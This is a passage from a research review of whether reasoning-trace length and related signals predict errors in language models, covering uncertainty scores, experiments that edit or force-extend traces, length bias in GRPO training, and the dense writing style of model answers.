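A study can overstate how well length works as a confidence score if length also affects how the study grades answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) examined this problem in question answering. Many earlier studies graded answers by how many words they share with a reference answer. One such measure, ROUGE-L F1, combines precision (the share of the answer's words that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer).

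Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model writes "The capital of France is Paris". Recall is 1, because the answer contains the only word in the reference. Precision is 1/6. F1 is

2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29.

Studies often count an answer as correct only if it scores at least 0.5, so this one would be marked wrong because it is a full sentence. A method that gives long answers low confidence would then get credit for detecting an error, even though the answer was correct.

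An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and half of each group are long. Length therefore predicts correctness no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. A biased grader fails 20 of the 30 long right answers but grades the rest correctly. It passes 30 short answers and 10 long ones, and fails 20 short answers and 40 long ones. Measured against these grades, length has an AUROC of 0.71.

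Santilli and colleagues prove that a grader's errors distort AUROC rankings whenever they are correlated with the confidence score being tested. Random grading errors only add noise and pull the AUROC towards 0.5. They then compared seven grading methods on four models and four sets of questions, and had people judge 450 answers. Length did about as well as more elaborate scores when the grader measured similarity to a reference answer, but came last when another language model judged the answers. The model judges agreed best with people and were the least affected by length.

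This doesn't undermine the main results on reasoning models. Devic and colleagues used a model judge, and Althoubi used exact matching, which accepts or rejects the final answer regardless of the text around it. Althoubi did find some bias on the multiple-choice questions, where the Gemma models sometimes gave a calculated value instead of an option letter. These responses counted as wrong and were longer than average. Cut-offs create a similar problem on AIME, where the models that reasoned reached the limit of 32,768 tokens in 8 to 11 percent of attempts. Neither problem affects the MATH-500 results much, since fewer than 1 percent of those attempts reached the limit.

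### Comparing answers of similar length

Other confidence scores may also depend on length, even if their formulas don't include it. Researchers can check this by comparing only answers of similar length. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) did this for three recent open-weight reasoning models on four sets of 1,000 questions, covering general knowledge, trivia, graduate-level subjects and olympiad mathematics.

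For each model and question set, they sorted the answers by token count and divided them into ten equal groups. They calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results, giving larger groups more weight. A score that depended only on length should fall to about 0.5. The averages over the three models were:

| Score | All answers | Answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.69 | 0.52 |
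| Highest token entropy in the response | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Average token entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy over ten attempts | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| TokUR (effect of small random changes to the model) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| U-Lens | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Comparing answers of similar length almost guarantees the result for length, so that result doesn't make length a bad score. TokUR was only slightly better than length in the full data, and it lost about half of its advantage over chance among answers of similar length. The performance of average token entropy and semantic entropy hardly changed, so they carry information that length doesn't.

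Braun and colleagues propose U-Lens, which finds directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to words expressing uncertainty rather than certainty. It measures how strongly the model's state at the end of the trace points along those directions, then multiplies the result by average token entropy. This requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to a commercial model.

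Length matching holds length fixed but not the problem, so a score that passes this test may still reflect the problem's difficulty. Removing length can also discard information that a user who wants the best prediction has no reason to ignore, so Braun and colleagues report results both with and without length removed.

Their length data also show why a confidence score with an AUROC near 0.7 still makes many mistakes. When they pooled the three models, the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the question set, but the two distributions overlapped substantially. An AUROC of 0.69 means that if we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the longer trace almost a third of the time.

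#### Padding a trace with numbers

Extra text can also change other confidence scores without changing the answer. Braun and colleagues took 24 easy questions, such as what colour snow is, and inserted reasoning traces of up to 20,000 tokens that only counted upwards from 1. Each time, they checked that the model would still give the same answer.

As the counting continued, uncertainty summed over all tokens rose because each new number added a little, while uncertainty averaged over tokens fell because counting is highly predictable. A long stretch of routine text can therefore make a model look less confident by one method and more confident by the other. The part of U-Lens that uses the model's state at a single point changed only modestly.

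#### Predicting errors before the trace ends

Length also has a practical disadvantage, because it isn't known until the trace ends. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) instead used the way uncertainty changes along the trace. Their features included the average uncertainty near the beginning, middle and end, and how steeply uncertainty fell. It fell more steeply and less evenly in correct traces.

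A simple statistical model trained on these features had AUROCs between 0.727 and 0.807 for five small models on grade-school mathematics. The best early result was 0.801, after 300 tokens. On a set of logic puzzles, AUROCs ranged from 0.519, barely above chance, to 0.799. Unlike length, this method needs labelled examples of right and wrong answers, and it isn't clear how well it would work on traces of tens of thousands of tokens.

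### Hedge markers

In a test on MATH-500, counting hedge markers such as "maybe" was no better than guessing after controlling for response length, even though it seems closer to measuring doubt than counting all tokens. The number of hedge markers in Qwen3-8B's responses initially had an AUROC of 0.807. To control for length, Althoubi ranked the responses by length and by number of hedge markers, fitted a line that predicts the second rank from the first, and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted ranks. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

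Althoubi concludes that hedge counts are informative only because they track length, and that this also explains Devic and colleagues' results for forking tokens. The evidence supports most of that conclusion, but there are two reasons for caution. First, a simpler correction, dividing the number of hedge markers by length, left an AUROC of 0.611, so some information remained. Second, the correction by rank can overcorrect. For Gemma-3-12B, it lowered the AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148, which taken literally would mean that extra hedging was a strong sign of a right answer. If most of a model's responses contain no hedge markers, subtracting the ranks predicted from length leaves mainly length with its sign reversed.

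Braun and colleagues found a similar but less complete fall. They counted how many different words from a list of uncertainty terms appeared in each trace. Among traces of similar length, the AUROC was 0.52 for Gemma 4, 0.54 for Qwen3.5 and 0.59 for Magistral. The words a model uses can add a little information beyond the trace's length, but how much depends on the model.

#### The ratio of hedging to checking

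A model may express doubt and then resolve it by checking its work. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, try to capture this with a ratio:

HVR = h / (v + 1)

Here h is the number of hedge markers and v is the number of phrases that signal checking, such as "let me check" or "substitute back". A trace with six hedge markers and two checks scores 6/(2 + 1) = 2. With five checks it would score 1, which indicates less unresolved doubt. Models use different phrases, so the researchers build a separate list for each model from 90 of its traces, without needing to know which of those traces were right.

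The counts of hedge markers and checks both tend to grow with length, so dividing one by the other removes some of the effect of length, but not all. A trace with two hedge markers and one check scores 2/2, or 1, while a trace with ten times as many of each scores 20/11, or about 1.8.

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Four supplied full traces, and three commercial ones supplied only summaries. The average AUROCs were 0.751 for the ratio, 0.696 for length, 0.745 for stated confidence and 0.741 for semantic entropy. Adding the ratio to stated confidence gave 0.790 and adding length gave 0.775, a difference that was not statistically significant. When added to stated confidence, length was slightly better on summaries and the ratio was better on full traces.

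A quarter of the traces contained no hedge markers, and 96.1 percent of these led to right answers, compared with about 80 percent of all traces. Pandey and colleagues reviewed the 54 apparent errors in this group by hand, attributed most of them to faulty answer keys, formatting or ambiguous questions, and raised the figure to 99.4 percent. This correction is one-sided because they reviewed only the answers marked wrong, so they couldn't find any that the grader had wrongly marked right.

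How well the rule works also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced summaries without hedge markers for 53 percent of questions, and 98 percent of those answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for only 7 of 775 questions and got 4 of them right. Traces without hedge markers are also likely to be short and to concern easy questions, so the lack of hedge markers may not explain their high accuracy.

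### Choosing among several attempts

When a model attempts a problem several times, the usual method is to take the most common answer. Weighting each attempt by a confidence score could improve on this. Suppose three attempts give 12, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and two give 15, with weights of 0.6 and 0.5. A plain vote chooses 12, but the weighted vote chooses 15, by 1.1 to 0.8.

Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the votes of eight attempts at each problem. Six used a single score each, including length, hedging, token entropy and agreement, and the seventh combined all six. Testing them on eight models and five sets of problems gave 280 comparisons with plain voting. None showed a significant improvement after a correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five passed the usual 5 percent threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

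Weighting rarely changed the result. The weighted and plain votes chose equally good answers 98.5 percent of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3 percent of cases. Weighting can't improve the result on many problems because either most attempts are right, so the plain vote is too, or none are.

Another likely reason is that all the attempts in a vote concern the same problem, so a score that mainly tracks difficulty will give them similar weights. But the experiment doesn't cover some other ways of using length, such as discarding the longest attempts before voting. The differences in length that Yi and colleagues found between right and wrong attempts at the same problem suggest that this could help.

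Agreement was the strongest single score in the study, but reasoning made it slightly less reliable. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. If a model gives six wrong answers, four of them "12" and two of them "15", the chance that two picked at random match is

(4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47.

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the average was 0.38 with reasoning off and 0.51 with it on. It rose in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five sets of problems. When wrong answers match more often, agreement is a less reliable sign that an answer is right. The AUROC of agreement for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 fell from 0.952 to 0.918, still above the 0.868 for length.

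### False alarms

AUROC doesn't show how many warnings will be correct, because it ignores how common wrong answers are. Suppose, with invented figures, that an alarm goes off whenever a trace exceeds a certain length. It flags 60 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones. Its AUROC is 0.70, close to the result for length in Braun and colleagues' tests. For 1,000 answers, it would give:

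| | 10% of answers wrong | 1% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 60 of 100 | 6 of 10 |
| Right answers flagged | 180 of 900 | 198 of 990 |
| Flagged answers that are wrong | 25% | 3% |
| Unflagged answers that are wrong | 5% | 0.5% |

The flag works equally well in both cases, tripling the odds that an answer is wrong. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3 in the first case (one wrong answer for every three right ones) and from 1:99 to 1:33 in the second. But someone who checked every flagged answer would find that a quarter were wrong in the first case and about one in 34 in the second.

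The alarm may still be worthwhile if checking an answer takes little effort, such as rerunning a program's tests, but it is poor grounds for rejecting an answer. For half of the flags to be correct when 1 percent of answers are wrong, the alarm would have to catch the same 60 percent of errors while flagging only 0.6 percent of right answers. Raising the length limit would reduce false alarms, but the alarm would also miss many more errors because the lengths of right and wrong traces overlap so much.

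## What happens when reasoning is lengthened, shortened or edited

To find out whether the extra text in long traces causes errors or only accompanies them, researchers have to change the text and see whether the answers change.

The experiments support the claim that text from an abandoned approach makes later errors more likely, and that forcing a small model to continue far past its stopping point lowers its accuracy. They give less support to the claim that models often replace right answers with wrong ones by reasoning too long. Some training methods also make wrong answers longer for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

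### Turning a trace into a graph

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed experiments, reported in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (ICML 2026). They tested ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini and several Qwen3 and gpt-oss models. Each model made 16 attempts at each of 300 competition problems from HARP and 198 science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

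Their hypothesis was that length is a surface sign of how much of a trace the model spends on approaches it later gives up. To measure this, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph. Every distinct step becomes a node, and an arrow runs from one step to another if the second uses information from the first. When the model drops an approach and tries something else, the new attempt branches off from the earlier step it builds on, not from the dead end. Claude colours the steps of failed attempts pink and the others blue. The Failed-Step Fraction is then

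FSF = number of failed steps / number of all steps.

Suppose a graph has 16 steps, and four of them belong to an abandoned attempt to use coordinates. The FSF is 4/16, or 0.25. A trace that took the same 16 steps in twice as many words would have the same FSF.

A "failed" step is one that the model abandoned, whether or not it was wrong. If a model makes a mistake in its second step and never abandons that step, its trace can have an FSF of 0. Claude isn't given the correct answer or told to judge whether steps are correct.

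### Failed steps and length as predictors

Feng and colleagues compared attempts at the same question by subtracting the question's average from each attempt's values. If a model's attempts at a question average 20,000 characters and half are right, a right attempt of 15,000 characters counts as −5,000 for length and +0.5 for correctness. They then correlated these differences across all questions that a model solved on some attempts but not others.

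A lower FSF was associated with correct answers in all ten models, on both mathematics and science. Shorter reasoning was also associated with correct answers in most models, but less consistently. A larger share of text spent reviewing earlier work was usually associated with wrong answers, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on mathematics when it reviewed more. All three relations were most consistent on the harder mathematics problems. On easier ones, some DeepSeek models did better when they wrote more.

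One weakness is that most models made their attempts at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. Some differences between attempts at the same question may therefore come from temperature.

The researchers also tested FSF as a way of choosing an answer. They had each model attempt every AIME 2025 problem and GPQA-Diamond question 64 times, then kept the attempt with the lowest FSF for each. On AIME, this was about 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate than choosing at random. Choosing the shortest attempt also helped most models, but not gpt-oss-120B. On GPQA-Diamond, choosing by FSF improved every model's results.

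Feng and colleagues call this causal evidence, but choosing among finished attempts doesn't change what happened in any of them. If early mistakes caused both the abandoned steps and the wrong answers, choosing attempts with fewer abandoned steps would work just as well. A random pick is also a weak baseline, because someone with 64 attempts would normally take the most common answer.

The selection rules can also fail. On a separate set of HARP problems, choosing the shortest or least-reviewed attempt reduced the Qwen models' accuracy to zero. The researchers suspect that Qwen's training data included those problems.

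### Removing failed branches

The stronger evidence comes from editing traces. Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120B, located a failed branch in each and cut off everything after it. The model then continued from that point eight times under each of three conditions: with the failed branch left in, with the branch removed, and with a short summary in its place. They did this separately for the first and the last failed branch. The percentages of right answers were:

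| Model | Branch | Left in | Removed | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | First | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Removing the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. The problem and the earlier reasoning stayed the same, so the text of the branch must have contributed to the errors. After a model abandons an approach, the text of that approach stays in its context and apparently keeps influencing each new token.

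The summaries included the fact that the approach had failed but left out most of the text. In three of the four comparisons, a summary gave more than 80 percent of the benefit of removing the branch, so the detailed text was probably more harmful than the information that the approach had failed. The exception was the first failed branch in gpt-oss-120B, where the summary barely helped.

These figures probably overstate the harm of a typical failed branch, because all the branches came from traces that reached wrong answers. In a trace that reached the right answer, a failed branch may have helped by ruling out a bad approach. Most continuations remained wrong after the edit, so failed branches explain only part of the errors. The result concerns the content of the removed text rather than its length, since removing useful steps would shorten the trace just as much.

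### Forcing a model to continue

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) lengthened the reasoning traces of three small R1-Distill models. Whenever a model was about to end its reasoning, they replaced the end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait".

On grade-school problems, the accuracy of R1-Distill-1.5B rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent as its average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at about 16,000 tokens. All three models showed a similar rise and fall, including on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. This pattern resembles Wu and colleagues' inverted U.

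The researchers imposed the extra text, so it must have caused the decline. But each "Wait" also suggests that something is wrong, and the longest traces were about 40 times as long as those the model produced on its own. So the result doesn't show that naturally long traces are wrong because of their length.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gains are an illusion, because longer reasoning makes the answers more varied without making the model better. They sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy. On the grade-school problems, the entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew to about 6,100 tokens.

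They illustrate the argument with a simple model in which answers are points on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with variance σ². The reward is another bell curve, with variance s², whose centre lies at a distance d from the centre of the answers. Writing S for s² + σ², the average reward is

1/√(2πS) · e^(−d²/(2S)).

The average reward is highest when S = d². With invented values of d = 2 and s² = 1, it is 0.054 if the answers don't vary, 0.121 if their variance is 3, and 0.074 if it is 24. Increasing the variance therefore raises the average reward at first and then lowers it, even though the average answer never gets closer to the target.

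The measured entropy fits this account but doesn't establish it. If the answers already centre on the correct one (d = 0), more variation can only lower the reward, and R1-Distill-1.5B started with 82 percent of its answers right. The experiment also doesn't separate lucky changes from real corrections, though accuracy improves either way.

Using about 16,000 tokens per grade-school problem in one long trace lowered R1-Distill-1.5B's accuracy by 11.8 points compared with normal reasoning. Dividing the same number of tokens among several attempts and taking the most common answer raised it by 10.1 points.

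### How often models abandon right answers

Forced continuation doesn't show how often models lose right answers when they reason normally. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, define the accuracy gained by stopping at a given point as

P(right if the model answers now) − P(right if it continues).

A score that predicts only whether the final answer will be right isn't enough to decide when to stop a model's reasoning. Suppose each of two attempts has a 50 percent chance of ending with the right answer if it continues, but the first attempt's current answer has a 75 percent chance of being right and the second's has a 25 percent chance. Both would get the same score, although stopping now would raise the first attempt's chance by 25 points and lower the second's by 25.

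To measure the difference, they interrupted R1-Distill-1.5B at regular intervals on MATH-500 and found 379 points at which its current answer was right. They ran four fresh continuations from each point. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

This need not conflict with graphs in which accuracy falls as reasoning goes on, because such graphs often include only the attempts still running at each length. Suppose four attempts are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, one right and one wrong attempt remain, so accuracy among running attempts falls from 75 to 50 percent without any answer changing.

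Zhou, Rong and Lin separated this effect from real changes in the answers. For R1-Distill-1.5B, accuracy among attempts still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The attempts that continued improved by 8.5 points, but removing the finished attempts, which were mostly right, lowered the average by 16.8 points. Continuing attempts also improved in the five other models, including Qwen3.5-2B from 2026. All six models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and all the problems were mathematical.

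Better stopping could add little accuracy in these tests. A rule with access to the right answer that stopped every attempt at its best point would have raised accuracy by 1.8 points for R1-Distill-1.5B and 2.5 for R1-Distill-7B. It would also have cut token use by 39 percent, which is the main benefit of early stopping here.

At 90 points where the model had a right answer, the researchers also inserted a false remark that it had made an error, along with a suggested wrong answer. The model was right only 32 percent of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6 percent of the time when it could continue, compared with 94.4 percent without the remark. A model can evidently recover from one misleading sentence, even though whole failed branches had a lasting effect in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

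*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports large gains from ideal stopping on tests that include images as well as text. When models reached a right answer and then went wrong, the cause was more often faulty logic or a reinterpretation of the image than bad arithmetic. Shorter traces did not reduce these losses. The tasks may explain part of the difference from the 3.6-point loss, which may not apply outside mathematics.

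Some measures also exaggerate the harm from longer reasoning. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) cuts traces short at successive steps and subtracts the final accuracy from the highest accuracy at any measured point. The result can never be negative, so chance variation alone will produce an apparent loss.

### Larger reasoning budgets

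A user can also lengthen reasoning by asking for more of it and letting the model stop on its own. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which asking for more reasoning lowers accuracy. In the simplest task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, and the model must say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two, but the prompt also includes irrelevant probabilities or program code.

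Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning. With larger reasoning budgets, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent with the probabilities and to about 80 percent with the code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed stable with the probabilities and improved with the code.

The irrelevant material also made traces longer without making the questions harder. Some questions imitated famous puzzles such as the birthday paradox but asked only how many rooms the text mentioned. Models often attempted an elaborate solution to the famous puzzle. A long trace can therefore reflect misleading wording instead of a hard problem.

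In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time had the strongest correlation with grades, at 0.73. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study time and more on weaker predictors such as sleep and stress. Giving it the habits and grades of 8 or 16 other students largely prevented this shift.

Gema and colleagues also let models choose their own length. They had each model attempt every question five times and ranked the attempts from shortest to longest. The two methods sometimes gave different results. On the counting task with five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent in its shortest attempts to 30 percent in its longest, but there was no such fall when the researchers imposed larger budgets.

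Logic puzzles showed a similar contrast between natural and imposed reasoning length. When no length was imposed, longer attempts were less accurate. As the imposed budget grew, however, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered, and o3's changes were within the margin of error. So part of the link between natural length and error probably comes from whatever made some attempts long. The comparison is inexact because models followed the requested budgets only loosely.

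The researchers designed these tasks to expose failures, but on standard arithmetic tests accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. A later study, *Lost in the Noise* (2026), repeated the natural-length comparison on four other tests. When the prompts contained no irrelevant material, longer attempts were less accurate on two tests and more accurate on the other two. When irrelevant material was added, longer attempts were less accurate on all four. Such material may therefore determine whether longer reasoning goes with better or worse answers, although the researchers again did not set the length of the reasoning.

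### Choosing and training for shorter attempts

If longer attempts at the same problem are less reliable, a system can discard them. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, start k attempts at once, stop when the first m have finished, and take the most common answer among those m. Keeping the first three beat an ordinary vote at every level of computation tested, and keeping only the first was preferable when little computation was available.

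Discarding long attempts can therefore work even though Althoubi found no benefit from weighting votes by length. But the method only chooses among attempts whose length was not manipulated, so its success doesn't show that a long, wrong attempt would have been right if the model had stopped sooner.

Training can test whether a model needs its long traces. Yi and colleagues sampled eight attempts per problem and rewarded each attempt as follows:

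reward = α · c − β · |L − L*|

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the attempt's length, and L* is the length of the shortest right attempt in the group. If no attempt is right, L* is the average length. With α = 2 and β = 0.001, a right attempt 2,000 tokens longer than the shortest right one earns 2 − 2 = 0, the same as a wrong attempt of length L*.

Despite this severe penalty, accuracy did not fall much. On olympiad problems, R1-Distill-7B's responses shrank from 7,762 to 3,410 tokens, while accuracy fell from 52.0 to 50.7 percent. On AMC problems, responses shrank from 7,414 to 2,580 tokens and accuracy rose from 66.3 to 75.9 percent. Much of the original text was evidently unnecessary for these problems. The higher AMC accuracy is weaker evidence that the extra text had caused errors, because the model was also trained further on mathematics.

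### How training can lengthen wrong answers

Training can make wrong answers longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of this growth to the division by length in GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

In GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. A right answer gets a reward R of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. Each attempt then receives an "advantage":

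A = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Each token receives A divided by the attempt's length.

Suppose that two of four attempts are right. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. If one wrong attempt has 1,000 tokens and the other has 10,000, the penalties per token are

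1 / 1,000 = 0.001 and 1 / 10,000 = 0.0001.

Training thus discourages each token of the short wrong answer ten times as strongly, so the model learns to write longer answers when it is wrong. It also learns to write shorter answers when it is right, because a short right answer earns more reward per token. Both effects widen the gap in length between right and wrong answers, even if every problem is equally difficult.

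Liu and colleagues' correction, called Dr. GRPO, divides by the same constant for every attempt, such as the maximum permitted length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. With a constant of 10,000, the two wrong attempts compare as follows:

| Wrong attempt | GRPO, per token | GRPO, total | Dr. GRPO, per token | Dr. GRPO, total |
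|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |

The penalties are smaller overall under Dr. GRPO, but only their relative size matters. Each token now receives the same penalty, so the longer answer receives ten times as much in total.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer with both methods while rewards were rising. With GRPO they kept growing after the improvement slowed, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Across five mathematics tests, the model's wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, with no loss of accuracy.

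Liu and colleagues also found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, a method related to GRPO, even though PPO's formula doesn't include it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers separate evidence that wrong answers drive the growth in output length. With a simpler training method, models that learned from both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than models that learned from right answers alone.

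This bias can't be the only reason that length predicts errors, because Althoubi found a strong relation even in Gemma models without reasoning training.

### Penalising drift instead of length

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, tried to discourage harmful reconsideration without penalising all long reasoning. They first sorted 960 AIME 2024 traces from Nemotron-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, into five groups by length. In every group except the longest, wrong traces recalculated the same numbers more often than right ones. In the shortest group, this happened 14.6 times per 100 words in wrong traces and 4.9 times in right ones. Hedge markers were about equally frequent in wrong and right traces. But each group mixed different problems, so difficulty could explain some of the gap in recalculation.

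Their training method, DASH, uses the answers that a model states along the way. A trace "drifts" if it contains the right answer at some point but ends with a wrong one. Suppose a model reaches the right answer, 279, confirms it, then reconsiders and finishes with 297. GRPO penalises the whole trace. DASH divides it at each stated answer and treats the parts differently:

- The reasoning before the first answer receives a small reward, because it led to 279.
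- The confirmation also receives a reward, but further confirmations would earn less and less.
- The reasoning from the confirmed 279 to 297 receives a penalty that grows as it continues, up to three times its starting value.

Changing a wrong answer to a right one earns a reward, so the model can still learn to correct itself. The whole trace also gets partial credit for having found the right answer, and this credit shrinks as the text after the drift gets longer.

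The researchers trained Nemotron-4B in several ways and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The percentages of right answers were:

| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.7 |
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 57.0 |
| GRPO with a bonus for brevity | 66.5 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 45.9 | 56.9 |
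| GRPO with DASH | 68.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.1 |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.5 |

Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised average accuracy by 1.3 points and barely changed response length. The model switched approach 41 percent less often and used 14 percent fewer hedge markers relative to length. So accuracy can improve because the content of the reasoning changes, even if its length doesn't. The bonus for short correct answers did no better on average than plain GRPO.

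The gain is modest and uneven. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by 2.8 points, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that DASH was best on that test. The method also still relies partly on length. When Lee, Dai and colleagues removed the growing penalty from GRPO with DASH, average accuracy fell from 57.5 to 55.3 percent. The results were more consistent across models. DASH improved on plain GRPO by 1.5 points in Olmo-3-Think and 4.1 points in Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

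DASH needs problems with known answers and reasoning traces that contain recognisable answers along the way. Mathematics problems and programming tasks with automatic tests can meet these conditions, but essays and open-ended research questions usually can't.

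## Why final answers have become dense

Training a model for shorter output can lead it to leave things out or to pack the same content into fewer words, which makes the text denser. Most research on length is about reasoning traces, but complaints about density are mainly about final answers.

In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes this style as "Claudish", the English of Claude Code and other coding agents. It uses technical terms such as "gated on" and "load-bearing" to state complicated relationships very concisely. Deng built a translator for it, but says that people who know the style understand it immediately. Some of the difficulty depends on what the reader is used to.

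A model may write a dense answer because the problem is hard, or because it learned to write that way in training. Clark and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that the density is a learned habit.

### The corpus and the six features

Clark and colleagues argue that human language balances ease of production against ease of understanding. Training that rewards only correct results doesn't preserve that balance, so they expected recent models to overuse constructions that save words but slow readers down. They collected three kinds of text from 14 models:

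- 120 chats on everyday topics, such as whether to take up the guitar at 40. Twelve models took part, with up to 12 replies per chat.
- 45 coding sessions, in which nine models fixed bugs in five public programs and answered the owner's questions.
- 980 persuasive essays by all 14 models, on seven school assignments.

The nine models in the coding sessions were four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five models were small versions of Llama and Olmo. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user in the chats and coding sessions. The researchers analysed only the text at the end of each model turn, excluding code.

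They measured six features. The examples come from the corpus, and the plainer versions are invented:

| Feature | Example | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pair | "verified red" | confirmed to fail |
| Long dependency | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | You won't learn any chords while the guitar sits in the corner |
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | the job that you hate |
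| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | something that generates soundtracks for horror movies |
| Noun used as a verb | "cushions price spikes" | acts as a cushion against price spikes |
| Inanimate subject with an animate verb | "this asymmetry bites" | this asymmetry causes a problem |

People read a word more slowly when the preceding words don't lead them to expect it. Clark and colleagues therefore count word pairs missing from their reference texts and calculate how surprising each word is given the previous two. Long dependencies strain memory, as in the guitar sentence, where the verb "teaches" comes nine words after its subject. Longer sentences have room for longer gaps, so the researchers adjust for sentence length.

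Leaving "that" out of a relative clause removes the word that marks where the clause begins. Stacked nouns leave the reader to work out which words belong together, as in the headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim". A noun used as a verb, or an action verb with an inanimate subject, can force the reader to reanalyse the sentence.

The counts also include constructions that few readers would struggle with, such as "the job you hate" and, among the nouns counted as verbs, "mirrors" in a sentence about a process that mirrors real-world challenges. Clark and colleagues didn't have people read the models' text or test how much readers understood.

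### Paraphrases and human writing

Raw counts mix style with subject matter, because a discussion of software bugs needs different words from a chat about dogs. To separate the two, the researchers used a translation model to turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English. This should change the wording while preserving most of the meaning. If a construction becomes rarer after the round trip, the original text could have expressed the same content without it.

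In all three settings, almost all of the nine larger models used rare word pairs more often than the paraphrases did. The same largely held for nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that". Relative clauses with "that" were less common in the models' text than in the paraphrases, which suggests that the models tend to leave out "that" when it is optional. In chats and coding sessions, the models also generally used more stacked nouns and long dependencies than the paraphrases did, but in essays they did not.

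Translation software tends to produce common wording, so it would probably remove some unusual constructions from anyone's text. But the same procedure had little or no effect on the measures of rare wording for the small models, which were the Llama models and the base version of Olmo, so translation alone can't explain the larger changes in the other models.

The Olmo results also suggest that training matters more than size. All three versions have 7 billion parameters. The base version learned only to predict text, the Instruct version learned to follow instructions, and the Think version learned to reason before it answers. The difference between original and paraphrase grew from base to Instruct to Think, and in Think it was as large as in the frontier models.

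This comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. The base version wrote only essays, so all three versions can be compared only on essays. In addition, a software problem gave Think a different system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) from the one the researchers intended.

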